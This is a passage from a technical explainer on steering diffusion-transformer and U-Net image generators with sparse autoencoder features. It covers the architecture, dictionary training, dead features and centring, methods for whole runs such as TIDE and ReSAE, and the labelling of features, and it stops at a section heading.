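# Steering image generators with sparse features: how edits are made, measured and limited

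## How a diffusion transformer makes an image, and what a sparse feature is

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Users mostly control them by rewording the prompt, but this tends to change more than the user wanted. Asking for a red dress, for example, may also change the woman and the room. Steering with sparse features instead changes the generator's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns to rewrite these activations as sums of a few directions. Many of those directions match something visible, such as a colour, an object or a drawing style. Adding one of them to the activations while an image is forming can change the image without changing the generator's weights.

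Most current work concerns the diffusion transformer (DiT), an image generator that uses a transformer to remove noise from image patches step by step. Several of the founding experiments used an older design, the U-Net.

### From noise to picture

The generator works on a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the image, rather than directly on pixels. A separate compression network converts images to latents and latents back to images. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer (DiT), and its latent for a 256×256-pixel image has 32×32 positions with four numbers at each. Nearly all large image generators now work on latents, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

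The DiT cuts the latent into square patches, and a linear layer turns each patch into a long vector called an image token. With patches of 2×2 positions, the example yields 16×16 = 256 tokens, each with 1,152 numbers in the largest model that Peebles and Xie trained. By the same arithmetic, FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter DiT from Black Forest Labs, turns a 1024×1024 picture into 4,096 tokens (*FreeFlux*, 2025). Each token keeps its place in the grid through every layer, so changing one token is roughly the same as changing one 16×16-pixel square, though not exactly, because tokens exchange information between layers.

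Peebles and Xie's model took a category label instead of a prompt. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) built the text-driven version behind Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. Pretrained text networks turn the prompt into a sequence of text tokens. The DiT joins these with the image tokens for attention, in which each token takes in information from the others, but it uses separate weights for text and image. Text and image tokens therefore influence each other, and the text tokens change as the image forms. FLUX.1 has blocks of this kind and also "single-stream" blocks, in which text and image share one set of weights (*Untwisting RoPE*, 2026).

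Between the first layer and the last stand the transformer blocks, 28 of them in the largest original DiT. A block does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}^{\ell} + F^{\ell}(\mathbf{h}^{\ell})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{\ell}$ is the set of token vectors entering block $\ell$, and $F^{\ell}$ is what the block computes from those vectors, the prompt and the current noise level. The running vector is called the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a vector inserted after block 14 is carried through blocks 15 to 28, and each of them can use it in its computation.

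The output of the whole stack is a prediction about noise. For training, Esser and colleagues mix a clean latent $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

so that $t=0$ is the clean latent and $t=1$ is pure noise, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. (Peebles and Xie used a curved mixing rule and had the network predict $\epsilon$ itself.) Generation runs the line backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a small portion of the predicted direction, runs the same network on the slightly cleaner latent, and repeats until $t$ reaches 0.

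A single large step from $t=1$ would produce a blur, because the latent there holds no trace of any picture and the best available prediction points towards the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. Taking small steps lets the layout form before the detail. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps when they evaluated their models. With 256 tokens and 28 blocks, that makes about 1.8 million activation vectors for a single small picture, and anyone editing activations has to choose among them.

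### Guidance and few-step generators

Multi-step generators usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt, with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one ($\varnothing$). At each generation step the network then runs twice, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

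$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $s=1$ this is the ordinary prediction. If a component is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of $s=4$ gives 1.4, far above both. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so $s = 1+w$. Higher guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. The second pass matters for steering because an edit can be applied to either pass or both.

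Few-step generators avoid most of this computation. They are made by distillation, in which a student network learns to produce in one to four steps what its teacher produces in dozens. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) started the student from pretrained diffusion weights and trained it on two losses. One pulls the student's output towards the teacher's denoised version of it. The other comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and penalises the blur that a single step would otherwise produce. The finished student needs no guidance pass.

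SDXL Turbo, a U-Net generator, was made with this method. A later version works on DiTs. In the user study reported in *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), SD3-Turbo matched the image quality of Stable Diffusion 3 in four steps instead of 50, but followed the prompt slightly less closely. FLUX.1 has a Schnell variant that can produce an image in one step and a Dev variant that needs at least 20 (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, 2025). A good deal of the evidence on sparse features comes from one-step models, which are convenient for research because each image leaves only one activation per token and block. Whether that evidence also holds for runs with more steps needs to be tested experimentally.

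### How a U-Net differs

According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream generators up to about 2023, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, were U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the latent grid in stages to a narrow middle and then enlarges it again, using convolutions to combine neighbouring positions. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which image positions draw on text vectors without changing them. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in SDXL Turbo, spread over the shrinking path, the middle and the enlarging path.

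Each block in a U-Net belongs to a particular stage and works at a particular resolution, whereas a DiT keeps the same number of image tokens and the same vector length at every depth. So a finding that a certain U-Net block controls style doesn't necessarily have a counterpart in a DiT.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to study either network is to take a neuron, which is one number in an activation, and find which images make it large. Often these images show a mix of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

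The leading explanation is superposition, in which a vector stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

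This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. These false readings do little harm while features are rare, because two neighbours seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can cut off small values. But neither of the two axes corresponds to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues note that it is unclear how far their findings from toy networks apply to real ones. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found neurons generally harder to interpret than SAE features, though a few neurons scored very well.

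### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions. An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, such as the residual stream of one image token after a chosen block, and passes it through two layers:

$$\mathbf{z} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

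The encoder computes $\mathbf{z}$, a list with one number for each feature, usually several times longer than $\mathbf{x}$. The sparsity rule $\phi$ sets most of these numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results. The features together form the dictionary.

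*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to enforce sparsity. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty on the activations to the training loss, which becomes $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$. The researcher has to tune $\lambda$, and the penalty pulls even correct activations towards zero. The TopK version keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so its training loss is just the reconstruction loss $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$.

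In a small example of this mechanism, activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has four features with invented names. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, all biases are zero, and $k=2$. The activation is $\mathbf{x} = (2,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder value | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| curved edge | (0, 1, 0) | 0.70 | 0 |
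| fabric | (0, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0 |
| petal | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The decoder rebuilds the vector as $2\,(1,0,0) + 1.06\,(0,0.6,0.8) = (2,\ 0.636,\ 0.848)$, with a squared error of 0.0064. "Curved edge" and "fabric" had positive values only because their directions overlap with "petal". If the rule had kept them, the decoder would have counted the same content twice and returned $(2,\ 1.336,\ 1.648)$. Real dictionaries are much larger. One that Shabalin and colleagues trained on FLUX.1 has about 64,000 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token.

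### Steering with a feature

Steering uses the decoder direction alone. While the image is forming, one adds a multiple of it to the residual stream of the chosen tokens,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

and lets the remaining blocks run as usual. In the miniature case, adding "red" with $\alpha = 1.5$ turns $(2,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$ into $(3.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature.

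The first such edits to images changed the generator's input, not its internal activations. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) edited vectors from CLIP, a network that summarises a picture as one vector, here of 1,280 numbers. Daujotas trained an SAE with 163,840 features on the vectors of 1.4 million photographs. About 58,000 features ever became active, and the rest were dead features. The generator Kandinsky 2.2, which accepts a CLIP vector as its instruction, turned the edited vectors back into pictures. The SAE's reconstruction captured 88% of the variance but lost some visual quality, so Daujotas added back what it had missed before generating. Later in 2024, Surkov and colleagues applied the method inside the generator, with dictionaries for blocks of SDXL Turbo, and showed some initial edits on FLUX Schnell. Work on DiTs became established in 2025,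 when Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 dictionaries from two one-step DiTs.

### Detecting and producing

People name a feature after the images that activate it, which is evidence about the encoder, but steering relies on the decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes this distinction, describing the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Training ties the two together only loosely, because the loss measures how well a direction helps reconstruct the activation and does not include its effect on the finished image. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about language models. A feature can therefore activate reliably on images of water and still do nothing when added, for instance because later blocks get their information about water from somewhere else.

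The clearest measurements come from language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words its decoder direction points to. The output score measures how much adding the feature raises the probability of the words its decoder direction points to. Few features scored high on both. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and steering with it at high strength produced only "school school school". A feature for hair, in a later layer, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. The test does not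 transfer directly to image generators, because it compares decoder directions with a vocabulary, and a DiT's decoder directions have no such link to words.

In images the gap looked smaller in one favourable test. Daujotas applied 200 randomly chosen features to a standard picture, and a human rater found the intended change clearly visible in 88% of the results. The features without visible effect tended to represent things like text or compression artefacts. The test was favourable because Kandinsky takes the CLIP vector as its instruction and the edits used 7.5 times the highest activation found in the data. Steering was more limited inside a DiT, where Shabalin and colleagues found that a feature for anime style changed the image when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect when it was "A person". They suspect that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to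 what the earlier layers have already put into the image.

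## Training a dictionary on an image generator

To train a dictionary, a researcher runs the generator on many prompts, saves the activations at one place in the network, and then trains an SAE to rebuild them. This training usually uses no image labels, so the features are the directions that help reconstruction most. Some SAEs for concept removal do use labels.

Surkov and colleagues used this method on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net generator. They made one-step images from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a public collection of machine-written captions for web images. The blocks they studied work on a 16×16 grid, so each block produces 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers per image, or 384 million vectors for the whole set. They trained TopK dictionaries on these vectors, with 5,120 features each, four times the length of a vector. No features were dead at the end of training.

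The usual measure of success is explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. With ten active features per position, the SDXL Turbo dictionaries scored between 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the block.

### Which block

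A dictionary describes one place in the network. To choose where to train dictionaries, Surkov and colleagues switched off each of SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks in turn and compared the images. Four blocks accounted for most of the change. Switching off the first of these changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. The last supplied most of the colour and texture. Of the two in between, one added local detail and the other had an effect that was hard to describe.

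One group chose layer 18 of FLUX Schnell because its activations are larger than other layers' and rough experiments, such as removing layers or swapping activations, all pointed to it. Shabalin and colleagues also did most of their work at layer 18, which is about halfway through the model's parameters.

Xu and colleagues compared depths more systematically, using 150 dictionaries across layers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 of two one-step DiTs, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. In all 30 matched pairs, the layer 2 dictionary reconstructed its activations better than the layer 26 dictionary but used a smaller share of its features. Early-layer activations seem to vary in fewer ways, which makes them easier to reconstruct and leaves fewer features for a dictionary to learn.

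Reconstruction errors also do more damage at early blocks, probably because every later block builds on them. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in PixArt, a DiT with 28 blocks, with their reconstructions and let the generator finish the image. They measured the damage with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. FID was 7.30 for the untouched model, 10.49 with the replacement at block 4, 8.92 at block 10 and 7.34 at block 28. Late blocks are therefore safer to reconstruct, but they leave fewer blocks to work an added direction into the image, so these scores don't establish which block is best for steering.

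### Residual stream or block update

At a given block, one can save either the residual stream after the block or only the update that the block adds to it. Surkov and colleagues used updates because they wanted to know what each block contributes, but a dictionary trained on updates leaves out what earlier blocks added. Shabalin and colleagues used the residual stream, as did Xu and colleagues. It includes that earlier content but also accumulates large differences in scale between directions. In FLUX.1, these differences nearly ruined the training.

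The choice between training on a block's update and training on the residual stream after it affects which directions the dictionary contains. It has little effect on how one applies a feature afterwards, since adding a direction to the update gives the same result as adding it to the residual stream just after the block. None of these three groups reports training both kinds of dictionary on the same block, so there is no direct evidence on which kind steers better.

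### Which denoising steps

Collecting activations from one-step generation takes the least compute, but the SAE then trains only on activations from a network that starts from pure noise. In a normal run, the network also processes many half-finished images, and a dictionary trained without activations from those steps could fit them badly.

Surkov and colleagues applied their one-step dictionaries, without further training, to four-step SDXL Turbo and to the original SDXL with 20 steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout both runs. They also compared the features active at neighbouring steps and found that the set soon stabilised. Some transfer to SDXL is to be expected, because SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL and started from its weights. Edits with these features also worked in SDXL. In FLUX, features from one-step Schnell changed images in four-step Schnell and in 25-step Dev,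 but the evidence is limited to selected pictures.

Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries on SANA-Sprint, a one-step DiT, and reused them in SANA, its multi-step teacher. In their steering benchmark, features moved the edited region towards the requested description 93% as much in the teacher as in the student, on average. Other parts of the image changed about 50% more in the teacher, but the same was true of dense directions computed from the teacher itself, so the transfer is probably not the cause.

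These results show that one-step features remain usable in longer runs, but not that one-step dictionaries are complete. A one-step dictionary might lack features for fine detail that appears only near the end of a run, and its explained variance could still be high if such detail accounts for little of the total variation.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

Reconstruction improves with a larger dictionary and with more active features. In the SDXL Turbo block that sets the composition, Surkov and colleagues raised explained variance (EV) from 0.63 to 0.74 by expanding the dictionary from 640 to 5,120 features while keeping ten active. Doubling the active features to 20 then raised it to 0.79. Using more active features makes each activation harder to interpret, because it becomes a sum of more parts, but it can still help with editing. The group's editing tests used dictionaries with 160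 active features.

Enlarging the dictionary brings diminishing returns. When Huang and colleagues put TIDE reconstructions into PixArt, quadrupling the dictionary's size lowered FID from 7.97 to 7.45, and doubling it again lowered FID only to 7.41.

Explained variance is also an imperfect guide to how much a reconstruction changes the image. Surkov and colleagues replaced block updates with their reconstructions and measured the change with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images that is 0 when they are identical. The composition block had the highest explained variance of the four, 0.74, but replacing its update changed the image most, with an LPIPS of 0.26. The block for colour and texture had an explained variance of 0.67 but an LPIPS of only 0.15. Evidently, a small error in layout changes the image more than a larger error in texture.

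The sparsity rule matters too. With an L1 penalty, the number of active features can vary from token to token, so that a patch of plain sky uses fewer than a face. With TopK it is the same for both. JumpReLU, the third rule in the sweep by Xu and colleagues, lets the number vary without shrinking the activations as L1 does. Each feature $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $\pi_i$ is the encoder's value before the rule applies, then

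$$z_i = \begin{cases}\pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the loss adds a penalty for the number of active features, whatever their size. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. The drawback is that the threshold is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so training has to rely on an approximation, and the researcher again has a penalty to tune.

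The penalties were difficult to tune. Xu and colleagues chose them in short trial runs, aiming for between 64 and 100 active features per token. After full training, the L1 dictionaries averaged between 56 and 121 active features, and the JumpReLU dictionaries between 51 and 226. The TopK dictionaries stayed at 64. Some of JumpReLU's good reconstruction scores therefore come from using more features, especially in the last layers.

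### Why most features died in FLUX.1

When Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1 Schnell without rescaling it, more than 99% of the features were dead. The remaining features, fewer than 1,000, seemed interpretable. Explained variance was above 0.60, so the reconstruction score alone showed little sign of the problem.

This happens because most of the variance in the activations, which have 3,072 numbers each, is in a few dozen directions. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and another hundred have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 900 + 100 = 1,000, so an SAE dictionary that describes only the large coordinate already explains 90% of it. Features for the large coordinate also have encoder values around 30, against around 1 for the rest, so they make up nearly all the features that TopK keeps. A feature that TopK never keeps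 contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from it and cannot improve.

A common remedy, known as AuxK, adds a second task to the loss. A set of dead features has to rebuild the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the active features left over, which gives them a gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$$

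Surkov and colleagues used a loss of this kind for SDXL Turbo. In FLUX.1, more than 99% of features were dead with or without the loss.

Rescaling the activations worked. Shabalin and colleagues used PCA whitening, which has two parts. The first few batches of data supply the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, next most and so on. A rotation $W$ turns each activation into coordinates along these directions. Then each coordinate loses its mean and is divided by its standard deviation:

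$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{white}} = \frac{W\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}}$$

Every direction now has variance 1, so the dictionary can also learn features for directions that originally had low variance. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Steering requires undoing the scaling, which turns a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ into $W^{\top}(\boldsymbol{\sigma}\odot\mathbf{d})$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication.

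Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation without the rotation did about as well. This fits the group's observation that the high-variance directions mostly coincide with single coordinates, so a rotation would change little. They could not say what those coordinates represent, but suggest image-level information from CLIP, the noise or the position of the patch. A drawback of whitening is that it makes errors in every direction count equally, including directions that may not affect the picture.

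### Centring, and a nearly perfect dictionary that was nearly empty

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in two other DiTs, so it is not limited to FLUX.1. They trained 150 dictionaries, one for each combination of two generators, five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the input. Each dictionary has 18,432 features and encodes activations of 1,152 numbers. Besides EV, they measured utilisation, the share of features active at least once in the last 256,000 training tokens.

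One TopK dictionary, at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, reached an EV of 0.9997 with a utilisation of 1.5%, meaning that only about 280 of its roughly 18,000 features were active. In a separate check, only one of 184 randomly sampled features was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. This dictionary would rank near the top on reconstruction, but it has very few features that could be used for steering.

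Two of the five input settings centre the data by starting the SAE's bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which the encoder subtracts from every activation, at the mean or the geometric median of the activations instead of at zero. This probably helps because a large shared offset otherwise dominates the encoder's values. Features that point away from the offset start out negative for almost every token and never become active.

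Centring raised utilisation in every matched comparison, with hardly any effect on reconstruction in most of them. Layer 14 of SANA-Sprint is typical:

| Sparsity rule | Centring | EV | Active features per token | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | none | 0.939 | 62 | 19.9% |
| L1 | mean | 0.946 | 87 | 85.7% |
| TopK | none | 0.964 | 64 | 78.2% |
| TopK | mean | 0.965 | 64 | 99.8% |
| JumpReLU | none | 0.967 | 110 | 12.3% |
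| JumpReLU | mean | 0.968 | 94 | 24.0% |

JumpReLU reconstructs best of the rules compared here, but it leaves most of its dictionary unused even after centring. Some of those features may be rare rather than dead, because 256,000 tokens correspond to only 250 full images in SANA-Sprint and about 63 in Nitro. Centring raised utilisation of the nearly unused Nitro dictionary only from 1.5% to 7.4%.

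Two other settings rescale the input, but neither raised utilisation consistently. One divides all activations by a single number, which preserves the ratio between large and small coordinates. The other standardises each token separately. In FLUX.1, by contrast, each coordinate was scaled separately and the same operation removed the mean, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from scaling and how much from centring. Xu and colleagues did not include scaling by coordinate in their sweep.

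Centred TopK is currently the safest starting point for training a dictionary with a broad set of features to inspect. For steering, centred L1 did slightly better in most of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. Dictionaries with very few usable features steered worst in those tests, but above a certain number, additional features did not reliably improve steering.

### Dictionaries made from the data itself

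Shabalin and colleagues also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary from activation vectors copied from the data, without training a network. ITDA uses a search method called gradient pursuit to approximate each activation as a sparse sum of the entries collected so far. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the activation to the dictionary.

Building an ITDA dictionary takes minutes, and each entry comes from a known patch of a known image. In FLUX.1, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs of similar size, and its entries scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability. On inspection, ITDA entries tended to represent colours, textures and regions of the image, while SAE features represented more concrete objects, such as hats and faces. This difference matters for editing, but the group's steering experiments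 used only SAE features. ITDA also has to run its search for every new activation, whereas an SAE needs one pass through its encoder.

### Dictionaries for a whole run

To describe a full run of 20 or 50 steps instead of a single step, the most direct solution is to train a separate SAE for each step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) credit this approach to Tinaz and colleagues in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. Each dictionary fits its own step well, but feature 12 at one step has no connection to feature 12 at the next, so someone has to match features across steps afterwards. A single SAE trained on activations from all steps needs no matching, but it has to handle activations that differ greatly in scale and content between noise and a nearly finished picture.

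Huang and colleagues designed TIDE to reduce that difference. TIDE is a TopK SAE that adjusts each activation to the current step $t$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mod}} = \mathbf{x}\cdot(1+\text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift. It starts from the weights that the DiT itself uses to adapt its layers to the noise level. For training data, Huang and colleagues took 80,000 captioned web images, added noise and recorded PixArt's activations. They also tested a second change, training on a random sixteenth of the tokens in each image. The results on held-out images, averaged over 28 layers, allow a comparison of the two changes:

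| Training | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Conditioning on the step reduced the squared error by 17 to 19%. Cosine similarity, which compares direction and ignores length, also improved, but mostly because of the sampling, which needs no information about the step. Huang and colleagues also report faster convergence with the conditioning.

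TIDE's reconstructions had a better FID than a plain SAE's in the default comparison (7.45 against 7.93), but a worse one at block 27 (7.64 against 7.34). Some damage doesn't show up in FID. In FLUX Dev, TIDE raised FID by only 0.04, but a score for putting the right colours on the right objects fell from 0.612 to 0.549. TIDE's codes are also not very sparse. The default keeps 5% of the dictionary active, or more than 900 features per token, compared with 64 in Xu and colleagues' TopK dictionaries.

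### Learning what changes between steps

Yeung and colleagues start from a different observation, that most of an activation is predictable from the one before it. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net generator, and kept six activations from each 50-step run. An SAE trained on all six joined together gives each feature a course through time, but spends much of its capacity on content that merely persists. Their method, ReSAE, removes this content first. For each transition from one saved step to the next, a linear regression predicts the new activation $\mathbf{a}_i$ from the previous one, after both have been put on a common scale:

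$$\min_{W_i,\mathbf{b}_i}\ \sum \lVert \mathbf{a}_i - W_i\mathbf{a}_{i-1} - \mathbf{b}_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Each position in the image has its own regression. The residual is the actual activation minus the regression's prediction, $\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (W_i\mathbf{a}_{i-1}+\mathbf{b}_i)$. For example, if a number was 2.0 at one step and the regression predicts 1.8 for the next, an actual value of 2.5 leaves a residual of 0.7. The SAE then learns to rebuild the first activation and the five residuals, joined into one vector, $[\mathbf{a}_0, \mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_5]$.

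Running the regression forwards recovers the activations, so no information is lost. But the training loss now penalizes different errors. Something that enters the picture at the third step and stays there would appear in every later part of an ordinary trajectory, but here it appears mainly once. Features should therefore be tied to the moment when something changes, and most are. In 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the measured change falls on a single transition, compared with 4% of those in the SAE trained on ordinary trajectories.

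To test whether this timing is real, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt in mid-run, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A classifier then had to identify the step from the change in the features, with 25% accuracy expected by chance. The designs had similar numbers of active features:

| Design | EV, activations | EV, residuals | Accuracy on the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
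| ReSAE | 0.47 | 0.31 | 45% |
| One SAE on ordinary trajectories | 0.58 | 0.18 | 31% |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 35% |
| One SAE per step, on residuals | 0.44 | 0.33 | 63% |

Compared with ordinary trajectories, ReSAE has an EV 0.11 lower on the activations and 0.13 higher on the residuals. Part of the drop comes from errors that build up as the regression carries them forward. When each reconstruction could start from the true previous activation, ReSAE scored higher, 0.76 against 0.72, though the regression alone accounts for 0.67 of both figures. Separate SAEs did best on the switch because each of their features exists at only one step, so the list of features that changed already identifies the step. When the classifier could use only the five most informative features, ReSAE did as well as the separate SAEs.

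Yeung and colleagues also compared ReSAE with an SAE built like TIDE on DiT-XL/2, the largest of the original diffusion transformers. This time they switched the category label at one of three steps. Both methods reconstructed activations about equally well. Using five features, a classifier identified the step in 62% of cases with ReSAE and 54% with the TIDE-style SAE. The advantage disappeared once the classifier could no longer use the overall size of the change.

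ReSAE's benefit for steering is less clear, since it steered only about as well as the other designs. It is most useful for finding out when a feature enters the image. But it ties the dictionary to a fixed set of steps, and its encoder needs the whole run before it can identify which features were active. A shared dictionary is more practical for trying the same feature in runs of 4, 20 and 50 steps.

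### Available dictionaries and the cost of new ones

Surkov and colleagues have released their SDXL Turbo dictionaries and the software they used to collect the activations. They also host web applications for adding features to images from SDXL Turbo, SDXL and FLUX. Shabalin and colleagues have published their training code for FLUX.1, and Xu and colleagues offer an online demo of D-Scope.

It is uncertain how much data other generators need, because published recipes differ more than tenfold. Shabalin and colleagues trained on 30 million tokens, or about 117,000 images at 256×256 resolution, while Xu and colleagues used about 410 million tokens. Large generators also need a lot of memory. FLUX.1 and its text encoder take up 48 GB before any SAE training begins, so Shabalin and colleagues compressed the weights to four bits per number. Yeung and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much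 smaller model, and needed about 11 hours on one A100 graphics processor to generate 52,500 images and save their activations. Training all the SAEs they report took about 672 hours of processor time.

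## Finding the feature for a wanted change

The features in a trained dictionary are directions with numbers but no names. To turn a dress red, someone has to find which of perhaps 18,432 features relates to red, then check whether adding it colours the dress. Researchers look at the images that activate each feature, compare a picture that has the attribute with one that lacks it, match a written description to each feature's image patches, or use regression to find a small set of features.

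### Reading the patches that activate a feature

The simplest method is to run the generator on many prompts, rank the images by how active a feature is in each, and look at the top-ranked ones. A heatmap over each image shows where the feature is active. Surkov and colleagues ranked images by a feature's average activation over all positions, which favours images where the feature covers a large area. Xu and colleagues ranked them by the feature's activation at its most active token, so an image can rank highly for a button feature even if the button is tiny.

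Surkov and colleagues examined the most active features in SDXL Turbo, a U-Net generator, for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Several features in the composition block matched phrases of the prompt, such as the tuxedo or the party. Features in the block for local detail matched suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. The heatmap alone could mislead, as it did for a feature that was active on a string of lights, because the images that activated that feature most strongly showed many kinds of party decorations.

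To find the feature for a wanted change, Surkov and colleagues suggest generating an image that should contain the attribute and checking which features are active where it appears. For a red dress, this means checking only the features active on the dress rather than the whole dictionary. This works for a few edits, but a searchable catalogue of all features needs automatic descriptions.

Shabalin and colleagues built a pipeline that uses Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe features in FLUX.1 and score the descriptions. As explainer, Gemini receives the images that most activate a feature, with the active areas painted blue. It describes the highlighted part of each image, then writes one description of what they have in common. As judge, it receives the description and a single image with the blue overlay, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match.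 They told the judge to be strict and to give vague descriptions low scores.

The group ran the pipeline at layer 18, where SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well and most neurons scored lower. The few neurons with very high scores tended to cover connected areas of the image with one fixed meaning.

These scores come from the strongest activations, so they may miss other things a feature responds to when it is weakly active. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the pipeline may pick up on simple characteristics such as colour. If every top image of a feature shows red clothing, "red clothing" will score well even if the feature responds to anything red. The scores also did not reflect the difference in content that the group saw by eye between SAE features and ITDA entries.

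A few features with good examples can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Xu and colleagues measured how similar a feature's top patches were to each other, using embeddings from the image network DINOv3. Across two generators and five layers, the median similarity was 0.234 for centred JumpReLU dictionaries and 0.225 for centred TopK ones. But in the typical JumpReLU dictionary, only 6% of sampled features were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, compared with 75% for TopK.

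### Comparing a picture with the attribute and one without

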